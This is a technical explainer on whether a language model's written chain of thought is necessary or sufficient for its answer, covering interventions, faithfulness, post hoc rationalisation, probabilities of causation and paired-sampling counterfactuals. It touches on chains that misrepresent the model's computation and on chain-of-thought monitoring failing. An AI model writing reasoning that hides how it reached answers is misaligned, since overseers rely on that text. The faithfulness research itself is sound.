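# Necessity and Sufficiency of Written Reasoning for a Language Model's Answer

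## Written reasoning, the answer, and the possible links between them

A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning a language model writes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Chains often improve answers to problems that take several steps. They also look like an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether they are one depends on what caused the answer. The text may have produced it, or the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

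A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in everything so far, the question included, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure separates reasoning from answer; the answer is simply the part that comes last. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the process as a product, which, leaving aside the instructions in the prompt, comes to:

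P(chain, answer | question) = P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

Each factor is a product over tokens. The last factor matters most here because it conditions the answer on both the question and the chain, and the formula doesn't specify how much each contributes.

People understandably read chains of thought as explanations, because the text is in ordinary language, comes before the answer, and usually leads to it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this reading is among researchers. They collected 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them by their claims. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument relied on the chain as a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. GPT-4o worked from excerpts, so the overall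 figure is rough, but the practice is hard to attribute to a few careless researchers.

### One sum, three cases

A simple sum shows why the text alone can't settle how written reasoning is linked to the answer. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses computing 99² + 99 + 1 in one's head to illustrate chains with redundant steps, chains with missing steps, and chains with neither fault. One way is to square first, which gives 99² = 9801, then 9801 + 99 = 9900, and finally 9900 + 1 = 9901. A worked example in *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation* (2025) uses a shorter way. The first two terms share a factor of 99, so they add up to 99 × 100 = 9900, and adding 1 gives 9901.

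In the first hypothetical case, the single computation, a model can't do this sum without writing. It squares first, works down to 9901, and takes its answer from the last line. In the second, the double computation, the same model writes out both ways of doing the sum, one after the other, and each ends at 9901. In the third, the recall case, a different model can give 9901 as soon as it reads the question, perhaps because the sum occurred in its training data. It still writes out the squaring method because it writes reasoning for every question.

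A reader who has only the transcripts can't tell the recall case from the single computation. The two texts match to the last digit.

### The causal picture

The question, the chain and the answer can be drawn as three points joined by arrows. One arrow runs from the question to the chain, because the model writes its reasoning in response to the question. Another runs from the chain to the answer. A third, the direct route, runs straight from the question to the answer. In the single computation, the model reaches 9901 through the chain. In the recall case, it reaches 9901 by the direct route, and the chain makes no difference to the answer.

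In causal inference, a variable in the chain's position is called a mediator. A survey, *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses the example of scurvy, where a sailor's food affects the disease through vitamin C. If someone holds vitamin C intake fixed and varies the food, any remaining change in the disease is a direct effect of the food. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this idea to language models, where a high direct effect means that the answer depends more on the problem than on the reasoning steps, and a high indirect effect means the reverse.

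A given task may not involve every link. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four patterns by whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone ("causal chain"), the instruction alone ("common cause"), both ("full connection") or neither ("isolation"). The design of these models generally permits full connection, since any token can depend on all the tokens before it.

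Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, investigated which pattern holds where. When they replaced GPT-4's reasoning with randomised reasoning, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.994 on addition and from 0.816 to 0.040 on multiplication. So the same model's answer can depend very little on its written reasoning for one kind of arithmetic and almost entirely on it for another.

Their test of the other arrow is too narrow, because a misleading hint is only one thing that can affect the answer without passing through the chain. They added a wrong suggestion to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect value. Accuracy dropped to 0.826 on addition but did not drop on multiplication. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, neither the hint nor the random reasoning made a significant difference, and Fu and colleagues classify the result as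 isolation. They describe such an answer as coming from the question itself, much as if from memory, but if the question counts as a cause, this is the direct route to the answer.

### Changing the text

A tester can find out which links are active by editing the written reasoning, but not just by reading it. In this kind of test, called an intervention, the tester replaces the reasoning with an altered version and has the model answer the same question. If the answer changes by more than the model's ordinary randomness would explain, the text influenced it.

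Mere agreement between the chain and the answer is much weaker evidence. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks in which a rule determines the answer from the intermediate text. In one task, the model checks a claim by answering a list of yes-or-no questions and then gives a verdict. On average, the verdict matched the model's own list about 72 per cent of the time. The researchers then edited the list so that it required a particular verdict. The verdict matched the list both before and after the edit in only about 49 per cent of cases. In about 23 per cent, it matched the original list but not the edited one, so it had agreed with the list without reliably following from it.

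A tester can delete the chain of thought, cut it short, corrupt a step, replace the text with filler such as a row of dots, or have the model write a new chain. Each test compares the original chain with a different baseline, so the chain's effect is defined only relative to the baseline used.

If the written reasoning is removed from a single computation and nothing replaces it, the model has to answer immediately. A wrong answer then shows that the model needed to write something, but it doesn't show whether the model needed those particular words or only the extra rounds of computation that come with more tokens. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length provides the extra rounds without the words.

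Corrupting the chain tests whether the text influences the answer, which can happen even when the model doesn't need the text. Suppose the tester changes the square to 9701 and adjusts the later lines so that the chain ends at 9801. If the model then answers 9801, it has followed the text. But the model in the recall case might also answer 9801, even though it could have produced the original result unaided. A fresh chain is the mildest baseline. It may well reach 9901 by way of 99 × 100, and the unchanged answer then shows that the model could do without the original chain, but not that it could do without reasoning.

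The effect of an edit also depends on whether the model can keep writing from the altered step, which gives it a chance to repair the damage, or must answer immediately. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may then change because the text is odd, not because the missing step mattered. They regard telling these two explanations apart as an open problem.

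Tests of this kind predate chains of thought. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) applied them to rationales, which are snippets of the input that support the classifier's output. Their comprehensiveness score is the probability of the predicted label given the full input, minus its probability once the snippets are removed. For the sufficiency score, they instead subtract the label's probability given the snippets alone. A good rationale therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first truncation and corruption tests on chains, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. In separate tests, they cut chains off after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model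 continue, reworded the text, and replaced it with dots. The chain changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. Rewording made little difference to accuracy, and the dots brought no gain.

The move from rationales to chains changed the test. A rationale is part of the input, so a classifier that receives only the rationale has no other information about that input. A chain is text that the model has added to the input. When Lanham and colleagues altered the chain, the model still had the question and could answer directly from it.

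### Faithful, post hoc, correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Post hoc rationalisation is reasoning that the model writes to justify an answer its computation had already determined, as in the recall case, even though the chain always comes before the answer in the text.

Post hoc reasoning and faithful reasoning are not exact opposites, as Lanham and colleagues note. A model might settle on 9901 by squaring and adding internally, and then write down those steps. The chain would be post hoc but still describe what happened. Conversely, a model might depend on its chain because the choice of words carries information that no human reader would notice. That chain would not be post hoc, but it would mislead anyone who took it at face value. When an edit to the chain changes the answer, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness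 of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) therefore concludes only that the model is not ignoring the reasoning, which suggests greater faithfulness. Faithfulness is also hard to test because it is a relation between the text and the model's actual process, and Lanham and colleagues had no separate access to that process to check their tests against.

Correctness is separate from faithfulness. If a model squares correctly, slips at 9801 + 99 = 9890, and answers 9891, its reasoning is wrong but may be faithful. In the recall case, the arithmetic is flawless but the chain is unfaithful. A model may also write 99² = 9081 and then continue with the correct values, 9900 and 9901. The erroneous line can't have led to the next one, so the model must have got 9900 by some means that it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. They are not quite consistent about whether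 faithful reasoning has to be sound. They say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then include it among the criteria they consider jointly necessary. The first position seems better if faithfulness concerns what the model did rather than how well it did it.

Experiments don't always separate the effect of reasoning on the model's answer from its effect on whether that answer is correct. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines only samples with a correct final answer, so that failure at the task doesn't confound the results. This also excludes chains that faithfully lead to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues define their measures by whether the model gets the right answer, while the truncation tests of Lanham and colleagues measure whether it gives the same answer as before, right or wrong. A step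 can matter a great deal by one of these measures and not at all by the other.

### Was it needed, and was it enough?

A chain of reasoning is necessary for a model's answer if the answer would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it would have produced the answer in a case where the model would not otherwise have given it. Causal inference expresses both as probabilities, but the sum already shows how one can hold without the other.

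In the single computation, the chain was both necessary and sufficient for the answer. In the recall case it wasn't necessary, because the model would have answered 9901 anyway. But the same text might well be sufficient for a model that can't do the sum unaided. Anyone who counts a chain as faithful whenever it is sufficient would therefore have to accept a chain that played no part in the answer.

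Testing for necessity instead gives the right result in the recall case but not in the double computation. If we delete the squaring method, the model still reaches 9901 through 99 × 100, and if we delete the multiplication, it still gets there by squaring. The answer is overdetermined, since either method is enough by itself. Removing one method at a time would therefore suggest that nothing in the chain matters, even though the model can't reach the answer when both are removed.

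## The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Malpractice law tests whether a cause was necessary. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care (Oberst and Sontag, 2019, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*). In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this test into a probability and defined a second probability for whether a cause was sufficient.

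### Three definitions

Let X be 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) is the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, and Y(0) is the value if they set X to 0. Every case has both values, although only one of them comes about. In *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) use three quantities. These are easiest to understand with a drug as the cause and death as the effect.

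The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). For a patient who took a drug and died, PN is the probability that the patient would have lived without it.

The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). In the drug example, PS is the probability that the drug would have killed a patient who did not take it and lived.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0), is the probability that a patient would die with the drug and live without it. It has no condition, so it applies to a patient we know nothing about yet.

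For a language model, X = 1 means that the chain is in place, X = 0 means that the baseline replaces it, and Y = 1 means that the model gives the answer in question. PN is the probability that a model that gave the answer with the chain would not have given it under the baseline. PS is the probability that a model that failed to give the answer under the baseline would have given it with the chain. Yu and colleagues apply PS to whole chains and PN to single steps.

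PS is easy to confuse with the rate at which the model gives the answer when it has the chain. In the recall case that rate is 100 per cent. But PS is calculated only over cases where the model fails under the baseline. If the baseline is an empty chain, the model never fails, so PS is undefined, while PN and PNS are both 0. In the single computation, PS, PN and PNS are all 1.

### A lawsuit over a drug

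Tian and Pearl illustrate the definitions with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the court has to decide whether the drug killed him. The manufacturer points to a randomised experiment in which 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it. The plaintiff replies that Mr A chose to take the drug, and produces records of patients who made their own choice, which show 2 deaths among 1,000 who took it and 28 among 1,000 who didn't.

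Together, the experiment and the records prove the plaintiff right, although the records alone seem to favour the manufacturer even more than the experiment does. According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, which makes 28 of the 2,000 patients in the records. The records already contain 28 deaths among the patients who didn't take it, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, and PN is exactly 1. Someone with only the experiment might have divided the excess deaths by the total, (16 − 14)/16, and put the probability at 0.125.

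The same data give a very different result for PS. Mr B has never taken the drug, has survived, and wonders whether to start. Because he belongs to the group that went without the drug and lived, his risk cannot be taken from the 0.2 per cent seen among people who chose the drug or the 1.6 per cent seen in the experiment. The data only place it between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. So it can be certain that a drug caused one person's death and very unlikely that it would cause another's.

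The experiment alone was misleading because the people who chose the drug differed from those who didn't. Similarly, if a tester doesn't control whether a model writes out its reasoning, the model may do so mainly for hard questions, and its answers with and without chains would then come from different sets of questions. The tester can avoid this by imposing both the chain and the baseline on the same questions. Tian and Pearl call a cause exogenous when, as in a randomised trial, its presence is unrelated to how the case would respond to it. The rest of the mathematics here assumes an exogenous cause.

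### Why the rates are not enough

Suppose the model gives the answer at rate p1 with the chain and at rate p0 under the baseline. A run is a question together with the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens. For each run, the answer may occur in both conditions, with the chain only, under the baseline only, or in neither. PNS is the share of runs in which the answer occurs with the chain only.

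The rate p1 is the sum of the "both ways" and "chain only" shares, and p0 is the sum of the "both ways" and "baseline only" shares. The four shares also sum to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns and leaves one share undetermined. More runs would not determine it, because they only make the estimates of p1 and p0 more precise.

The free share does have limits. The "both ways" share can't be larger than p1 or p0. It also can't be smaller than p1 + p0 − 1, because two groups that add up to more than the whole must overlap by at least the surplus. Subtracting it from p1 gives the bounds that Tian and Pearl derived:

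max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The other two quantities follow by division. PN looks only at runs that succeed with the chain, which are a share p1 of the total, and PS looks only at runs that fail under the baseline, which are a share 1 − p0:

PN = PNS / p1

PS = PNS / (1 − p0)

Tian and Pearl derived the bounds using linear programming. The bounds are sharp, meaning that each value in the range corresponds to some mechanism consistent with the two rates. Narrowing the range requires a further assumption or another kind of data.

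### Monotonicity and the excess fraction

The usual assumption is monotonicity, which for a chain means that it never prevents an answer the model would have given under the baseline. Epidemiologists know it as "no prevention". It sets the "baseline only" share to zero, and everything else falls into place:

PNS = p1 − p0

PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

The formula for PN is the excess fraction used in epidemiology, the share of the rate among exposed people that exceeds the rate among unexposed people. It is also called the "attributable fraction", a name Tian and Pearl object to because the formula is only a ratio of frequencies without causal assumptions. Epidemiologists use the formula for PS to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor, and the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed it as an account of how people judge the strength of a cause.

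Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is still the lower bound on PN whenever p1 exceeds p0. This bound supports the rule, used by courts, that a defendant is responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. If p1 is more than twice p0, the excess fraction is above one half, and so is PN. The rule favors the defendant, since PN can be above one half even when the risk has less than doubled. Likewise, if a model gives an answer more than twice as often with a chain as without it, the chain was more likely than not necessary for any given one of those answers.

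Monotonicity looks doubtful for written reasoning, though Oberst and Sontag describe the assumption in general as plausible but untestable. A model that could have recalled 9901 may make a slip in its written arithmetic and follow it to a wrong answer, and every such run belongs in the "baseline only" group. If p1 is lower than p0, the assumption is false. A p1 above p0 doesn't confirm it, because p1 − p0 is only the net gain, and the chain may help in many runs and hurt in a few. For a given net gain, each run that the chain spoils implies one more that it rescues, so PN and PS both rise above their monotone values.

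### Two worked cases

Suppose a model gives the answer 90 per cent of the time with its chain and 60 per cent of the time under the baseline. The table shows three ways 1,000 runs could produce those rates.

| | Chain never prevents the answer | Two outcomes are independent | Chain prevents the answer as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer both ways | 600 | 540 | 500 |
| With the chain only | 300 | 360 | 400 |
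| Under the baseline only | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Neither way | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| PN | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PS | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In every column 900 runs succeed with the chain and 600 succeed under the baseline, so we can't distinguish the columns by these two rates. But the possible ranges for PN and PS are narrow enough to be useful. PN lies between 0.33 and 0.44, so the chain was necessary for somewhat less than half of the answers. PS lies between 0.75 and 1, so the chain would have corrected at least three quarters of the baseline failures.

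If the success rate under the baseline rises to 88 per cent and the rate with the chain stays at 90, between 20 and 120 runs in 1,000 succeed only with the chain. Dividing by the 900 runs that succeed with the chain gives a PN between 0.02 and 0.13, so the model would also have succeeded without the chain in at least 87 per cent of those runs.

PS, on the other hand, can lie anywhere between 0.17 and 1. It depends only on the 120 runs that fail under the baseline, and the success rates don't show how many of those would also fail with the chain. With the chain, 100 runs fail. If these are all among the 120, the chain corrects only 20 of the baseline's failures, which gives a PS of 0.17. If none are, it corrects all 120 but causes 100 other runs to fail that would have succeeded under the baseline. In general, the two success rates barely constrain PS when the model usually succeeds under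 the baseline.

The problem also arises with real measurements. GPT-4's accuracy with its own reasoning, as measured by Fu, Bao and colleagues, can serve as p1, and its accuracy with randomised reasoning as p0. On multiplication, PN is then at least 0.95 and PS is between 0.81 and 0.85, so both are narrowly bounded. On addition, where both accuracies were close to 1, PN is at most 0.006, but PS could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. A high PS is therefore poor evidence that a model used its reasoning, unless PN is also high.

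### Running the same question both ways

All this arises because in medicine a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can go back and try the other option. Tian and Pearl remark that we can never observe the combination that defines PNS, in which the effect occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it.

A language model is different because it keeps no internal memory from one run to the next. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes current models as stateless in this sense. A tester can therefore give a model the question with the chain, then the same question with the baseline, without the first run affecting the second.

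Whether this reveals the counterfactual depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same text should always lead to the same answer. The tester can then see which of the four groups each question belongs to. PN is the fraction of questions answered correctly with the chain that the model failed under the baseline. Calculating it no longer requires bounds or the monotonicity assumption, and for a single question PN is either 0 or 1.

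In practice, models that run on graphics processors give varying results even at temperature zero, as Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They measured the variation in token probabilities and found it significant except where a probability was close to 0 or 1. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, the remaining variation should affect only the few items where a model gives two options almost equal probability. *M-GATE* also notes that an early divergence can grow over a long chain of thought. A test that lets the model continue reasoning after an edit is therefore more exposed to stray variation than one that asks for the answer at once. Running each condition several times would show how much variation there is.

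Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero. For those that do, the result describes behavior at a setting their users may never choose. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when the program always takes the top token. If people use a model with random sampling, it is natural to ask about the answers it gives them, which again depend on chance.

### Pairing the random draws

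With random sampling, a model may be right with its chain and wrong under the baseline purely by chance. To say whether *this* answer would have occurred without the chain, we have to decide which random draws the model would have used in the baseline run.

PN depends on how the random numbers used in the two runs are related. Suppose the program draws U uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the model gives the answer if U is at most 0.9 with the chain, or at most 0.6 under the baseline. If both runs use the same U, the chain was necessary exactly when U fell between 0.6 and 0.9. That is 0.3 out of the 0.9 that led to success, so PN is 0.33. This is the monotone pairing, since any U low enough for the baseline is also low enough for the chain. If the baseline run draws a new number independently, it fails 40 per cent of the time, and PN is 0.40. If the baseline run uses 1 − U, it fails when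 U is below 0.4, and PN is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

These are the three columns of the table. They have the same model, text and success rates, and differ only in how the draws are paired.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, argue for treating the outcomes under different settings of a cause as independent where that is reasonable. PN and PS then become single numbers. When nothing else influences the effect, PN is 1 − p0 and PS is p1, which gives the 0.40 and 0.90 in the middle column. Galhotra and Halpern consider the assumption appropriate if we can observe everything else that acts on the effect, and inappropriate if a hidden factor may influence the outcome under both settings. For a language model, the obvious candidate for such a factor is the random draw. The outcomes are independent by construction if the tester draws new random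 numbers for the second run, but not if the tester reuses the old ones.

Independent draws can make PN and PS positive even when the chain has no effect. If a model ignores its chain and gives the answer 90 per cent of the time either way, drawing new random numbers for each run gives a PN of 0.10 and a PS of 0.90, entirely by chance. With shared draws, the two runs always agree and both probabilities are 0. This seems a good reason to prefer shared draws when the question is what the chain contributed to a particular answer.

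#### The Gumbel-max model

Sharing draws is harder for real text, because the model chooses among many thousands of tokens rather than between success and failure. One could divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as its probability, and choose the token whose segment contains U. Oberst and Sontag show that the result then depends on the order of the segments, which is arbitrary. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the second outcome originally occurred, the third would have occurred under the intervention when the segments are in numerical order, but the fourth would have occurred when the last two are swapped. The first result is also odd, because the intervention made the third outcome less likely and left the second's probability unchanged.

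To rule this out, Oberst and Sontag require what they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome that occurred can change to another only if the other's probability is multiplied by a larger factor. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, where the program picks A. It would still have picked A if the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, because that change raises A's probability and lowers B's.

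The Gumbel-max model meets this requirement. For every possible token, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then chooses the token with the highest total. This method chooses each token with exactly its assigned probability. To find the counterfactual, the tester keeps the same random numbers, substitutes the new probabilities and again chooses the token with the highest total.

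Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when the cause and the effect each have two values. So if a model can answer only "yes" or "no" with one token, sharing the Gumbel draws gives the first column of the table, with PN equal to the excess fraction. With more than two possible answers, monotonicity can fail. Suppose a chain raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raises that of one wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.39. The wrong answer's probability grows by a much larger factor, so in some runs the chain will replace the right answer with the wrong one, even though it makes the right answer more likely overall.

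#### Replaying a run

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They had the models answer 2,000 prompts from real conversations, replaced one randomly chosen token in each answer, and had the models rewrite the rest. The new text stayed closer to the old when the models reused the original random numbers than when they used new ones. In one example, the researchers renamed a ship's captain from Lyra to Maeve. The story diverged from the original after a few words with new random numbers, but with the original numbers it matched word for word for a while before diverging and ending happily instead of sadly.

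In that example, an apparently irrelevant change altered the ending even though the random draws were held constant. When a model writes a long passage after an edit, shared draws may therefore leave a good deal of variation that has little to do with the edit's meaning. Chatzi and colleagues mention that the method could be used to measure how much different parts of an output contribute to its conclusion, but their experiments don't test this.

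Reusing a random seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random numbers, won't always give the answer the same random numbers in both runs. If the model wrote a chain of 200 tokens and then its answer, the answer used the 201st set of random numbers, but a second run that begins at the answer would use the first set. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by recording the state of the random-number generator at each token so that they can restore it later. If the chain and the baseline differ in length, researchers still have to decide which positions correspond. Matching answer to answer is the natural choice for a one-token answer, but there may be no natural choice for a passage of free reasoning.

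In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) generate counterfactuals for text when nobody recorded the random numbers used to sample it. They sample random numbers that would have produced the observed text, then use these to generate its counterfactual. Their interventions alter the model itself, for example by editing a fact it has learned. The counterfactuals showed that interventions aimed at gender had the side effect of changing unrelated completions. Ravfogel and colleagues also explain why the choice of pairing matters. Two accounts of how a model samples its tokens can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Because p1 and p0 are results of interventions and PN concerns particular cases, two such accounts can agree on both rates and still differ on PN.

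#### How much weight the pairing can bear

The Gumbel pairing is arguably more than a convention. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library for running models, works this way. The random numbers actually exist in the computer's memory, so once the positions are matched, there is a definite answer to what the same numbers would have produced.

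But PN would change if the program used a different sampler, even if the model and the probability of every text stayed the same. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also points out that this type of counterfactual always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred. Here, that biases PN downwards by making the original answer more likely to recur in the counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual stability needs to be justified for each application, and that two common sampling options, which restrict the choice to the most likely tokens, can violate it.

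Sharing draws can also reduce the number of samples a comparison needs, and this benefit doesn't depend on any of the above. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used shared draws to compare different models on the same questions, and reached the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples. Sharing draws changes how outputs are paired without changing each model's own rates. The same algebra applies to one model with two texts. In the first worked case, the difference between two runs has a variance of 0.33 if they are independent and 0.21 with the monotone pairing, so a tester would need about a third fewer pairs of runs to estimate p1 − p0 equally well.

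For a sampled answer, it seems safest to report p1 and p0 with the bounds on PN, and to state the pairing if PN is given as a single number. A claim that the model needed its chain should be based on the lower bound, and a claim that it didn't should be based on the upper bound, so that either claim holds for every possible pairing.

### Questions about necessity in the world

Several papers on language models use PN and PS for a different purpose. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) examines whether models understand which causes are necessary or sufficient for effects outside the models themselves. In one problem, the cause is a number's being divisible by 3 and the effect is its being divisible by 6. The true PN is 1, because a number divisible by 6 would no longer be so if it were not divisible by 3. The true PS is 0.5, because about half of the numbers not divisible by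 3 are even, and only these would become divisible by 6 if they gained a factor of 3.

González and Nori asked three models factual and counterfactual questions about the numbers from 1 to 400, then calculated PN and PS from the answers. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, almost exactly the true values. GPT-3.5 was nearly flawless on direct questions about divisibility, but in a smaller test its error rate on counterfactual questions was above 25 per cent. On two harder problems, about sums of integers and sharing sweets, none of the three models matched both true values. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a probability. The formulas assume monotonicity and consistent data, but the models' factual and counterfactual answers contradicted each other. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) also assumes monotonicity when calculating PN and PS, which it uses to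 assess how well models comprehend questions.

Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, point out that comparing averages can hide errors. A model can arrive at the right PN through mistakes that cancel, such as calling a cause necessary in one case where it wasn't and unnecessary in another where it was. They therefore counted the individual cases in which a model's factual and counterfactual answers together imply the wrong verdict on necessity, and did the same for sufficiency. Training a small model, Phi-3 mini, on both factual and counterfactual questions roughly halved its average rate of wrong verdicts on the relationships it had trained on, across three problems from medicine, engineering and school mathematics. The gain didn't always transfer to other relationships, and when the training had covered the same cause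 but a different effect, the model did worse than before.

In all this work, the cause and the effect are facts about numbers, patients or sweets, and researchers can check what the model says about them. When the cause is a model's own chain and the effect is its own answer, nobody asks the model about necessity. A model could describe the divisibility problem perfectly and still give an answer that doesn't depend on any of the reasoning it wrote about it.

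The point about cancelling errors does apply here. A PN of 0.4 across 1,000 questions may mean that the chain was necessary on certain questions and never on the rest, or that it was sometimes necessary on all of them. To find out which, a tester has to run each question separately, and many times at ordinary temperatures.

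## Whether the model needed the reasoning as a whole

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question twice, first letting it reason before it answers, then making it answer immediately as a baseline. If it gives a particular answer only when it reasons first, it had to write something before it could give that answer.

### The forced-answer test

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ran this test on four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. For the condition without a chain, they started the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and read off the probability of each answer option as the next token. This gives p0 in one pass through the model, without sampling.

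Estimating p1 takes far more computation, because a model can write many different chains for one question and they don't all lead to the same answer. Bürger and colleagues sampled chains in batches of 1,000 for each version of a question. Their experiments took about 5,000 hours on data-centre GPUs, so they tested only models of at most 31 billion parameters.

This test treats writing any chain as the cause, so PN here concerns whether the model had to reason at all, not whether it needed the particular chain it wrote.

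Some commercial models return text without probabilities, so a tester has to estimate p0 by forcing an answer many times and counting how often it matches the target. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p0 is below 0.01, the tester needs about 300 forced answers that all miss the target, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

### Why hard questions nearly settle PN

When a model almost never gets the answer unaided, PN hardly depends on monotonicity. Bürger and colleagues count a chain as necessary for an answer if p0 is below 0.01. If p1 for the same question is 0.5, the excess fraction, which is the lower bound on PN, is at least (0.5 − 0.01)/0.5, or 0.98. The pairing of the random draws can matter a good deal on easier questions, but here it can only move PN between 0.98 and 1.

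The excess fraction equals 1 − p0/p1, so it depends on the ratio of the two rates. With p0 at 0.01, a p1 of 0.05 guarantees only that PN is at least 0.8, and a p1 of 0.02 guarantees only that it is at least 0.5. A low p0 therefore doesn't guarantee a high PN if the model also rarely gives the answer with a chain. Bürger and colleagues avoid this problem with a second condition, imposed for a different purpose. They keep a question only if deleting some fact from it lowers p1 by more than 0.08, so p1 must be above 0.08, which puts PN above 0.87.

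Guessing weakens the test on questions with few options. If a model always gets a yes-or-no question right with a chain and can only guess without one, p0 and PN are both 0.5. The model needed the reasoning to work out the answer, but it would guess correctly half the time without it.

Bürger and colleagues therefore chose problems with many options. The models had to pick one of 10 thyroid conditions, one of 48 diseases, or an athlete's Olympic sport from a list of 14. Even so, a model that spread its guesses evenly over the 10 thyroid conditions would give each a probability of 0.1, ten times the threshold. To pass, a model answering at once must favor some other option.

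A fourth set of questions gave the opposite result. These were multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is A", and the Qwen-3 models picked the hinted option much more often without a chain than with one. So the chain often prevented an answer that the model would have given without it, which violates monotonicity. The lower bound on PN for the hinted answer is then zero.

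### What the verdict depends on

A forced-answer test gives a result for one model on one question. An average over a mixed set of problems can hide large differences between them. For example, GPT-4 relies heavily on its chain of thought for multiplication but not for addition.

The result also depends on how the tester gets the model to answer immediately, because an instruction may not be enough. In an experiment in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Qwen-3 8B was instructed to answer questions from AMC 8, an American mathematics contest for younger pupils, without reasoning. On 22 per cent of the questions, it still wrote something in its thinking block, the part of the output set aside for reasoning. A tester who counted all the answers as given without a chain could overestimate p0 and make the reasoning look less necessary than it was.

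The opposite error is possible too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared models' accuracy with a chain of reasoning and when prompted for the answer alone. Without a chain, Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, was right on 3 per cent of questions about whether a text was positive or negative, and on 2 per cent of mathematics questions. The paper concludes that Kimi-K2.5 and another model, MiniMax-M2.5, cannot function without step-by-step reasoning. To rule out a formatting problem, it tested three wordings of the request, the strictest being a system message requiring exactly one word. In this comparison, it reports 0 per cent accuracy without a chain and 79 to 96 per cent with one.

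The sentiment result is too low to support that conclusion. A model that always replied "positive" would be right on about half of a balanced set. A score near zero suggests that the model often gave no usable label, perhaps because it started to reason despite the instruction. All three wordings are requests for a bare answer, which the model can fail to follow. PN would still be high under this baseline because the model did not give the right answer, but the reason may have little to do with whether it could judge the text.

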